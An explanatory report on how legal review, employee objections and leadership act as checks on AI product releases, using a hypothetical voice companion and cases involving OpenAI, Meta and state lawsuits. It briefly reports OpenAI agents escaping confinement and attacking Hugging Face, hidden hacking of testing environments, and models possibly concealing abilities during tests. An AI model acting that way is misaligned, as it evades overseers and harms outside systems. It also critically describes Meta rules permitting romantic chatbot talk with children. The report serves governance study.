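# Legal review, employee judgement and leadership as safety checks on AI products

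## How an AI product gets released and who can object

Before a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) product to the public, people inside the company check whether it works, whether it is lawful and whether it could hurt anyone. These checks make up the company's release review. The lawyers who advise on the product, the engineers and researchers who build and test it, and the leaders who decide whether to release it can all stop or change it at this stage. Regulators, courts and reporters usually get involved later, when people are already using the product.

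Outsiders learn how AI companies review releases mostly from documents the companies publish. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which describe how they find and handle catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They warn that a written commitment may not match what a company does, so a low score mainly shows that the framework contains few commitments outsiders can hold the company to. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

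### A companion three weeks from launch

Suppose a company is three weeks from launching a voice companion. People talk to it as they would to a friend, and it remembers what they tell it for months. It runs on a language model that the company released last year. In a six-week trial with 400 volunteers, most people use it for a few minutes a day, but by the end 19 are talking to it for more than four hours a day. Several of the 19 tell the testers that they see their friends less. Two call the support line in distress the evening an update wipes the companion's memory. The testers suspect that some users are becoming dependent on it, but they can't tell whether the companion causes people to withdraw from their friends or whether lonely people are more drawn to it.

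Nobody in the trial has come to serious harm, so a reasonable person could argue for launching. But Runyon notes in *Human layer of AI* that teenagers have taken their own lives after interacting with AI chatbots.

### From design to monitoring

The product manager, who plans the product and answers for its schedule, decides at the design stage what the companion is for and how the company will measure its success. If the measure is minutes of conversation, the 19 heavy users look like the best customers in the trial. The engineers decide how much the companion remembers and whether it ever suggests ending a call. Product counsel, the in-house lawyer who advises the team, sees a description of the features. Runyon passes on advice from Cecely Richard-Carvajal, a consultant on technology and human rights, to distinguish harm caused by a product's design from misuse by bad actors. Users can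 become dependent on a companion that works exactly as planned, so a team that asks only how bad actors might misuse the product will miss that risk.

During testing, the engineers and the safety team know more about the model than anyone else in the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, every covered model goes through automated tests before release, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the results leave doubt, the company can order slower tests, such as having human experts try to make the model misbehave. Employees often use a new model before the public does, and OpenAI's November 2026 *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a stage with its own tests and monitoring.

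Many decisions at this stage never come before a committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, makes this point about an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Employees had to decide how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a partial fix. A tester at the companion company makes a similar but smaller decision when she files the 19 users under "engagement" or "possible harm".

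Then the product manager submits the companion for approval. Product counsel gives or withholds legal sign-off, which is the legal department's recorded agreement, often with conditions, that the product may be released. Counsel's client is the company, which limits how the lawyer may act on a concern. The safety team writes a recommendation, and some products also go to a safety committee. OpenAI's committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose conditions.

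The companion might never reach such a committee. OpenAI's framework covers new frontier models, but covers a new feature on an existing model only if the feature makes the earlier reports out of date. It also tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but promised to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that persuasion might now become a matter for regulators or for OpenAI's usage rules.

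OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company's practices line up with Californian and European law, does list harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). But its examples are influence operations and election interference, and OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after launch. Slow dependence on a friendly voice fits neither document well, so it would probably stay with the product team, its lawyer and the ordinary safety staff. The details may change because OpenAI has been rewriting the older framework since August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

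At OpenAI the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. A board committee can demand reports, and the board may reverse the decision. Under the 2026 framework the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. When it does deploy a model, it records why the risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. An employee can later cite that record to support an objection.

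After launch, the people who watch the product in use know it best. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described teams that monitor usage, enforce its rules and pass what they learn back to the safety teams. Runyon recommends fixed triggers for a new review, such as a product update, a move into a new country or a pattern in user complaints. The companion needs these triggers more than most products do, because six weeks is a short time to detect dependence. By the time dependence appears, the product is also harder to withdraw, since withdrawing it after a year would hurt the users the company is worried about.

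Three weeks before launch, knowledge of the 19 heavy users might be spread through the company like this:

| Who | What they know about the 19 | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and testers | They have heard the calls and spoken to the users | How features work; whether to report a worry |
| Safety team | The usage figures and the testers' notes | What else to test; what to recommend |
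| Product manager | The figures, and what a delay would cost | Features, schedule, contents of the review file |
| Product counsel | The trial results, if someone attached them | Whether to sign off, and on what conditions |
| Safety committee | Nothing, unless someone refers the product | What to recommend to the chief executive |
| Chief executive | A line in a one-page summary | Release, delay or cancel |
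| Board | The product's name on a list of launches | Whether to ask for more or reverse the decision |

Power to decide grows from the top of the table to the bottom, while direct knowledge shrinks.

### Four tasks of a check

For the testers' worry to change the launch, someone has to notice the hazard, state it, and get it to a person who can decide, and nobody can later reverse that decision. If any one of these four steps fails, the company may release the product unchanged.

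Whether anyone notices a risk depends on who is close to the product and how much time they have. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies in October 2026 that "those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else" (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They have a stake in this claim, but safety staff do run the tests. Time is scarcer than closeness to the product. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

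A hazard is stated clearly enough when someone outside the project can act on the description. A chief executive can't do much with "Some users are very attached." She could decide whether to spend four weeks on a trial if she were told, "About one trial user in twenty talks to it for over four hours a day, several see friends less, we don't know the cause, and a four-week trial with a shorter memory would help us find out." OpenAI has tried to make describing hazards part of how it trains new models. Under guidelines from September 2026, a colleague looks for holes in the team's safety argument and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond.

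Escalation means taking an unresolved concern to someone with more power to resolve it. The *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible violation, or a concern about how the company applies the framework, and ask for a summary of test results. This route suits a colleague who thinks a biological-weapons test was sloppy, but it may not suit the companion's testers, whose worry lies outside the framework.

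Decisions can also fail to hold because the launch date moves, a new manager interprets the condition loosely, or the feature ships inside another product. They are more likely to hold if the company set the condition before anyone knew the result. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early signs that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach Critical, the framework's highest level of cyberattack capability. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* reported that OpenAI had concluded that it did. The framework already required stronger safeguards at that level, so nobody had to win an argument for them under launch pressure. No existing rule specifies how to respond to the finding about the 19 users.

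### Advice, hold and veto

Advice, a hold and a veto differ in what happens when the person in charge disagrees. A chief executive can reject advice and launch the same day. A hold stops the launch until someone meets a stated condition, such as completing a four-week trial. Someone more senior can override the hold and release the product anyway, and a well-kept record will show who did it. The others who share in the decision cannot override a veto.

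Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises leaders, but they can decide without its participation, and it has no power to "filibuster". It is reasonable to prevent stalling, since a committee that could block a launch by failing to meet would have a veto it never had to explain. But the rule goes further than necessary, because a deadline for the group's advice would prevent stalling without letting leaders skip the advice altogether. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory committee but only 50% for its capacity to challenge management, and no company scored higher on the latter.

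For training runs, OpenAI's safety checks go beyond advice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out the September guidelines, which the company was still putting into practice. The senior reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto a run, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A run also pauses automatically if staff leave a priority alert unanswered. These powers cover only training, so they would not apply to the launch of an AI companion built on last year's model.

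*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, argues that four groups should each have two separate powers. Each would have to sign off on a risky release, so any one of them could veto it. Each could also press a "big red button" in an emergency to halt things until people had time to think, and a mistaken press would cause a delay of a few days. The commentary cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it, while the people deciding were under political pressure.

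Job titles reveal little about which power someone has. Product counsel can place a hold if the company's release system blocks a launch until a lawyer records a sign-off. The same lawyer's objection is only advice if the product manager can tick a box marked "legal consulted" and carry on. Published frameworks often leave these powers unclear. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on rules for go/no-go decisions, one of their better results. But on steps as serious as pausing development, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is unclear who has the last word or a veto. Richard-Carvajal's test, as Runyon reports it, is whether the safety process can delay a launch, halt a deployment or force a redesign, and a hold passes it if overrides are rare.

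### The three lines

Risk managers in many industries sort these roles with the Three Lines of Defense model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies. The people who build and run the product form the first line and own its risks. Safety, compliance and legal staff form the second line and oversee the first by setting standards, advising and objecting. Internal auditors form the third line. They check whether the first two lines are doing their work and report to the board. Schuett argues that the model could expose risks that no one is covering and help the board oversee management.

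The companion's engineers and product manager are builders. Product counsel is formally an overseer, but she sits with the product team, shares its deadline pressure and may help write the warnings she later approves. A safety researcher who designs the companion's safeguards and later evaluates them is both a builder and an overseer.

At real companies, too, it can be hard to separate the people who decide on releases from those who challenge them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and also oversees the company's safety policy, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell which group the post belongs to. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of preparedness runs capability tests, sets risk thresholds and determines when a release needs restrictions. Companies also give lawyers different roles. The technology company G42 has its general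 counsel, who heads its legal department, on its AI governance board. Amazon sends any finding that a model has crossed a critical threshold to legal counsel, its security chief and the executive in charge of the model. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for updating the 2026 framework.

Overseers also depend on the people they oversee. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks its chair. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, management could reorganise such a team, which is the case for auditors who answer to the board.

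Internal audit is also the check that AI companies most often lack. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, scored zero on it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, has since named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as external assessors working inside the company. They examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. An internal auditor would also check whether the companion's review file had left out the 19 users.

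### Evidence from older industries

Much of the best evidence on these checks comes from carmakers, aircraft builders and social media companies. Lawsuits, accident inquiries and leaks have put their internal memos on the public record, so researchers can see who knew of a hazard, whom they told and what happened next. AI companies have only begun to produce such a record, but an engineer with a deadline or a lawyer with an awkward test result faces much the same pressures there as at a carmaker.

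The comparison with older industries is weaker on what tests can show. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries learned safety gradually from accidents, while some AI harms could be irreversible and a model's abilities can improve faster than its safeguards. Unlike a brake or a wing, a model might also hide what it can do during a test. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

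Social media is the closest comparison for the AI companion. Its harm can build up through ordinary use, and time spent on the product can be both a measure of commercial success and a warning sign. But a social media feed does not talk to users by name and remember what they said months ago, so evidence from social media may understate how strongly the companion draws people in.

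## What lawyers review before release

Product counsel checks what the law requires of the company and who could sue it, while safety staff check whether the product will hurt anyone. The two reviews can reach different conclusions. An AI companion that slowly cuts some adults off from their friends may break no law, but one that benefits all its users still breaks US federal law if it stores, without parental consent, the voices of children the company knows are twelve.

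### From intake to repeat review

The review starts when the product manager fills in an intake form describing what the product does, who will use it, what data it collects, where it will launch and how the company will advertise it. Counsel can only review what reaches her, and ACC Docket's *Why Legal's Cross-functional Role Is the Key to Scalable Enterprise AI*, an article for in-house lawyers, warns that AI coding tools let teams launch features in days instead of weeks or months, often bypassing the usual design and feature reviews. A company can guard against this by setting its release system to reject anything without an intake number.

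Suppose the companion's form has the trial results attached. It also states that all 400 volunteers were adults, that new users will only have to type in a date of birth, and that the draft advertisement calls the companion "a healthy way to feel less lonely".

The legal department then sorts the product by risk, because it can't study every change equally closely. A new button needs a checklist, while a medical feature needs counsel, privacy specialists and safety staff. The level of review depends largely on the questions on the sorting form. If the only question is whether the product uses a new model, the companion would go to the quick queue, since it runs on last year's. It would go to full review if the form included questions about whether the product remembers personal matters, builds a relationship with users or could attract children.

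Next, counsel questions the product team. Olga Mack, a former general counsel, lists seven questions in Above the Law, a legal news site: what the system is, where its training data came from, which laws apply, whether it is fair and accurate, whether anyone can explain its decisions, who owns its output, and what the company will do when something goes wrong. Mack also wants tests designed to find problems rather than confirm optimistic assumptions. This review would work well for a hiring tool, but none of the seven questions covers whether a product that works properly could harm its user, which is the main difficulty with the companion.

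So the companion's lawyer also has to ask whether anyone proposed a shorter memory and, if so, why the team turned it down. She has to ask what the companion does when a caller mentions suicide, and what happens to a user who wants to stop. She also has to ask who approved the word "healthy" in the advertisement, and on what evidence.

Counsel usually responds with conditions. "Monitor heavy use" is a poor condition because nobody can tell when the team has met it. "Before launch, run a four-week trial with a shorter memory and send the results to the safety team" is better, especially if it names the person responsible. Counsel then approves the release, approves it subject to the conditions, or refuses. The approval should cover one version of the product, in listed countries, for users of a stated age, with the advertising counsel has read.

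The company keeps a record of what counsel saw and asked, and who disagreed. WilmerHale's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's guide from early 2026, recommends central records of approvals and assessments for AI tools that a company buys. The same practice suits tools it builds. Facts about the product belong in a separate file from the legal advice, because engineers will need the facts and attorney–client privilege may keep the advice confidential.

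The guide also warns that an AI model can "drift" after it passes a review, as its settings and data change, until it no longer complies. Changes by the company's own engineers can matter just as much. The update that wiped the companion's memory left two users distressed enough to call for help, yet few engineers would think to send a memory update to a lawyer. Changes like this therefore have to trigger a new review.

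### Which laws make a lawyer object

Product liability law lets an injured person sue over a defective product. In many US states, the plaintiff can show that a design was defective by pointing to a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the companion, that alternative might be a shorter memory. If the company finds in testing that a shorter memory halves heavy use but launches the long memory anyway, it will have produced the evidence the plaintiff needs. Skipping the test is not much safer, because the plaintiff's lawyer will ask why the company didn't run it.

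Courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage.

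AI companies may also lack a defense that social media companies have long relied on. Section 230, a federal statute, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But a companion's words come from the company's own system, which makes it hard for the company to call itself just a platform, as the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz told Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, cautions that the legal answers don't exist yet.

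Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Advertising the companion as "healthy" could be deceptive when the company's own file lists 19 people who talk to it for over four hours a day. Omitting the heavy use could also be deceptive if a reasonable buyer would want to know about it. WilmerHale recommends that technical and legal staff together check every public statement about AI, from advertisements to investor calls. The lawyer can act quickly here because deleting a sentence makes very little work for the product team.

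Privacy law matters more for the companion than for most products, because users tell it about their families, illnesses and quarrels for months. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal data from a child under 13. Newer state laws deal with companions directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. New York has a similar law, which requires operators to remind adults as well as minors that the companion is not human.

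Finally, three statutes regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Their main duties are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of the largest models above $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful |
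| Before release | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new or substantially changed model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Document the model; test the most powerful ones and reduce serious risks |
| After an incident | Tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the state within 72 hours | Tell the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
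| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. But it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which does not cover users becoming dependent on a friendly voice. A new product built on last year's model may not even require a new report.

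The EU act comes closer to covering the harms a companion might cause. It counts a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident, so a company might have to report a suicide linked to the companion. The act also requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, and it bans systems that exploit weaknesses arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation and cause significant harm. It is an open question whether loneliness counts as a social situation.

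### How the 2026 lawsuits change the risk

State attorneys general have used existing consumer law against chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI early in the year, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, combining claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. Fortune (2026) reported that several states also subpoenaed OpenAI that month over its users' safety, while the company was preparing to go public.

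Then on October 14 eight states sued OpenAI separately, each in its own courts. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, describes allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people toward suicide. The complaint from Arizona is a useful guide for a company lawyer. As Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, summarizes it, the state alleges five things:

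- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight.
- It hid its use of human-like behavior and flattery to make users dependent.
- It designed an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
- It offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
- It failed to secure its testing environments and hid the hacking incidents that followed.

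These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. But a lawyer can compare the five claims with the companion today, and at least three would need little rewriting to apply to it. The advertisement uses the word "healthy", the companion behaves like a friend, the age check is a box where users enter a birthday, and a six-week trial found heavy use that nobody has explained.

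Zweifel-Keegan shows that the other states add their own legal theories. Arkansas alleges defective design. Montana relies on a privacy law against design features that significantly extend a minor's use without consent. Iowa stresses harm to older residents, which can raise the penalties. Older people living alone are an obvious market for a voice companion. The states want civil penalties, data deletion, and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until specific safeguards are in place.

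OpenAI responded in part that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. A similar average would be a weak defense for the companion, because its typical user also spends only a few minutes a day on it, and the 19 heavy users still exist.

States are also challenging the release process. The eight states accuse OpenAI of speeding up its safety testing. Florida's central claim, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, is that the company systematically overrode safety concerns to gain market share. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that Florida also accuses OpenAI of moving up the launch of its model GPT-4o in 2024 and of flawed safety testing. A decision to shorten the companion's trial could therefore be used as evidence in court.

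The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is asking for the same kind of material. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). An investigator with both marketing and safety records can compare what a company told the public with what its testers found, so product counsel should make that comparison before launch.

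Companies can owe far more under consumer law than under the AI statutes. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found the social media company Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer law and ordered it to pay $375 million, Fortune (2026) reported. That is only $5,000 per violation, but the total was large because so many people used the product. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children, according to Levy. Both cases mainly concerned social media, but a lawyer who looks only at SB 53 and its $1 million fine will badly underestimate what an unsafe AI companion could cost.

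### The memo on the companion

Counsel's memo to the product manager, with a copy to the general counsel, might make these points:

1. **The facts.** The trial produced 19 heavy users, and we don't know why. At the same rate, 100,000 customers would include some 4,750 such users, though volunteers may not resemble customers. The testers' notes are attached in full.
2. **The law.** I know of no law that forbids a launch to adults. The main risks are state claims for deception and unfair design, and product liability claims from injured users. The trial makes the harm foreseeable, so the company could not later say that it came as a surprise.
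3. **Before launch.** Remove "healthy" from the advertisement. Tell users that the companion is an AI system. Test what it does when someone mentions suicide. Replace the birthday box with a stronger age check. Complete the four-week trial with a shorter memory. I withhold sign-off until the team has done all five.
4. **After launch.** Send the product back for review if more than one user in twenty exceeds four hours a day, before any change to memory, and before any launch to minors or in a new country.
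5. **Who may decide otherwise.** Only the chief executive may override this hold, in writing and with reasons.
6. **What I have not decided.** This memo does not address whether the company ought to sell a product on which some people may come to depend. The safety team will answer that separately.

The five conditions will probably delay the launch by at least a week, since the new trial alone takes four weeks. The product manager will dislike the fifth condition most and may ask which law requires a longer trial. Counsel has to admit that no law explicitly does. She argues that skipping the trial would look unreasonable to a jury that knows how things turned out. This is a fair argument, but it is a prediction, and a determined executive can decide to take the risk.

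The last point is the easiest to lose when the memo is shortened. The memo may appear in the chief executive's one-page summary as a single line, "Legal: approved with conditions", and a busy reader could take that to mean somebody has judged the companion safe.

### The chatbot rules Meta approved

Approval is weak evidence that a rule is safe, as Meta's chatbot rules show. In August 2025 Horwitz revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one answer marked acceptable, the chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

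According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these rules, and so had its chief ethicist.

Some other passages were strict, barring a chatbot from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice and requiring it to refuse requests for nude images of the singer Taylor Swift. In both areas, a company can easily imagine who would sue. This pattern suggests that the reviewers were looking for lawsuits rather than harm, though that is only an inference.

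Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romance with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and acknowledged that enforcement had been uneven. Meta left other passages that Reuters had questioned unchanged and declined to release the new version. Horwitz told Hendrix that senior people at Meta said they had never intended to authorize such conversations. He added that the wording was perfectly clear and that the company was using the document to train its model. If Meta's account is right, several departments signed rules that some of their members had not read closely or had not understood. Otherwise, they read the rules and accepted them, and in either case their approval was a weak safeguard.

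Court documents described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) show that Meta staff raised the problem some nineteen months before Horwitz's report. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the company's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic AI characters under 18 for adults was not "advisable or defensible", and Meta's global safety head agreed. Messages from March 2024 show that staff had also pushed for parental controls and that, by their account, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected them. The filing contains no messages by Zuckerberg. Meta accuses New Mexico, which obtained the documents, of cherry-picking, and says they show him directing that explicit chatbots be off limits to younger users.

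Meta made the changes later, under public pressure. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until it had built a new version. In July it promised to alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). Since October parents have been able to see the topics their children raise in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

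### Can a company lawyer be a gatekeeper?

Legal scholars call someone a gatekeeper if a wrongdoer needs their cooperation and they can prevent the wrong by refusing it. For example, an auditor can stop a sale of shares by refusing to certify the company's accounts. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman argued that the law should hold gatekeepers liable for failing to refuse only if ordinary penalties don't deter serious misconduct and the gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to prevent it. They must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it even if the client objects and could look for a more obliging gatekeeper.

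Product counsel is well placed to detect problems. She sees the trial results, the advertisement and the contracts, often before anyone outside the company knows the product exists. ACC Docket goes further and says legal departments have a "bird's eye view" of most of the company, though it is a magazine for in-house lawyers and may be biased in their favor. She can also put concerns in terms that executives listen to, so a manager who dismisses a tester's worry may reconsider when a lawyer mentions $375 million.

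An in-house lawyer is much less independent than an outside professional. John Coffee, in his 2006 book *Gatekeepers*, explains why an outside professional might refuse a client. An audit firm has many clients, all of whom pay for its good name, so it gains little from helping one of them cheat and could lose a great deal. An in-house lawyer has only one client, which pays her salary, often partly in shares, and decides whether she gets promoted. Coffee's argument for trusting gatekeepers therefore mostly doesn't apply to her.

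In *The Banality of Fraud* (2005), Sung Hui Kim uses social psychology to explain why decent in-house lawyers approve things they shouldn't. As employees, they obey their superiors. As the company's agents, they take its side and so read doubtful facts in its favor. As members of a team, they don't want to be the one who spoils the launch. The companion's counsel could feel all three pressures in a single meeting and sincerely conclude that 19 people is not very many. But in *Gatekeepers Inside Out* (2008), Kim argues that in-house lawyers' closeness to the business gives them a better chance than outside lawyers of discovering misconduct and stopping it.

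Even a brave lawyer assesses legal risk, which is a poor measure of harm to users. Harm creates legal risk only where a law covers it, the victim can prove it, and somebody brings a case. A product name that infringes a rival's trademark could stop the launch in an afternoon because the rival would certainly sue, whereas adults who gradually stop seeing their friends after they start using an AI companion may not connect the two and may never sue.

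A lawyer's advice usually doesn't bind the company. Under the professional rules for American lawyers, the client decides what to do. A lawyer may not help with a crime or a fraud, and she can resign, but she can't block a lawful launch she considers reckless unless the company has given her that power.

### The duty to report up the ladder

The rules do give her one way to go above an executive who ignores her. Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, makes the organization her client rather than any manager in it. If she knows that someone in the company is breaking the law, or intends to, in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury, she must act in the company's best interest. Normally that means referring the matter to higher authority and, if it is serious enough, to the board.

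If the board won't deal with a clear violation, the model rule says the company's lawyer may, but need not, disclose confidential information outside the company, and only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the company. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, left that permission out of its version. Another model rule allows a lawyer to disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, and California has a narrower exception for criminal acts.

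Rule 1.13 might cover the companion's advertisement. If the product manager insists on the word "healthy" after reading the trial results, counsel can claim to know of a deceptive practice that will injure the company. The rule barely applies to heavy use of the companion, because counsel only suspects harm, no law clearly forbids it, and the people it would injure are users, not her client.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has stricter rules, known as Part 205, for lawyers who represent companies before it. Congress ordered them in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material breach of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty or a similar violation must report it to the chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must investigate. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate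 response within a reasonable time, she must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. She may also tell the SEC in some cases, such as to prevent a violation that would cause investors substantial financial injury.

These rules will matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public, but they protect investors. They would apply to the companion if, for example, the company told shareholders that its trials had found no safety problems. They would rarely apply to product counsel, who doesn't usually work on securities filings. A junior lawyer who does can comply by telling her supervisor. Only the SEC can enforce the rules. It considered requiring lawyers to resign publicly when a company failed to respond, but never adopted the requirement.

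Reporting up also depends on the board's willingness to listen. Under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, directors may be liable to shareholders if they set up no working system for reporting problems or consciously ignore red flags, so a written warning from counsel is hard for them to ignore. But WilmerHale notes that Delaware's courts had not yet applied the doctrine to AI, and cites a 2025 survey in which only 36% of boards had a formal framework for governing AI and 6% had set metrics for management to report on.

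### Keeping sign-off from becoming permission

The simplest way for a company to keep readers from mistaking a lawyer's signature for a judgment that the product is safe is to ask for two signatures. The lawyer signs a statement that she has found no legal bar to releasing this version to the specified users with the specified claims. Someone on the safety team signs a separate statement about harm, and neither can sign for the other. The summary for the chief executive gives each signature its own line, so a missing one is easy to see.

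At least three departments approved Meta's rules, so more signatures alone won't help. When several departments sign the same 200 pages, each may assume that another has read the difficult part. It would be better for every reviewer to list the sections they read and the questions they asked. Someone who works on child safety should have to approve the actual examples in rules about children, since a general principle can sound harmless but permit harmful answers.

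The release system should enforce counsel's conditions by blocking the launch until a named person records that the new trial is complete. That person's pay and promotion should depend on the general counsel rather than the product manager whose launch they might delay. The general counsel should be able to reach the board without asking the chief executive first.

The chief executive still makes the decision and may launch the companion on the original date. But she would have to override the hold under her own name, with the testers' notes in front of her and the safety team's line on the summary still blank.

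## When legal advice keeps evidence of harm out of sight

Counsel took a risk by attaching the testers' notes in full to her memo on the companion. The notes might persuade the chief executive to shorten the companion's memory, but two years later they could also convince a jury that the company knew about the harm and launched anyway. When Meta settled with the states in August 2026, the privacy group EPIC pointed out that the states' claims had relied heavily on Meta's own research and internal messages.

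A company worried about evidence of harm can fix the product, or it can limit what it learns, or at least what it puts in writing. It can do the latter without destroying any documents. A lawyer can advise against a study, reword its questions, soften the report or cut the list of people who receive it. Any of these may be sensible legal advice at the time, but they can also prevent the person who decides on the launch from learning about a hazard.

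### What privilege covers

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client asks for or receives legal advice. In a company, it covers junior employees as well as executives, but it belongs to the company, so a tester can't give it up. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects what lawyers prepare for a lawsuit.

Courts allow this secrecy so that clients will tell their lawyers about bad plans while the lawyers can still talk them out of those plans. Judge Yvonne Williams, in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, quotes a remark attributed to the American lawyer and statesman Elihu Root that about half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop".

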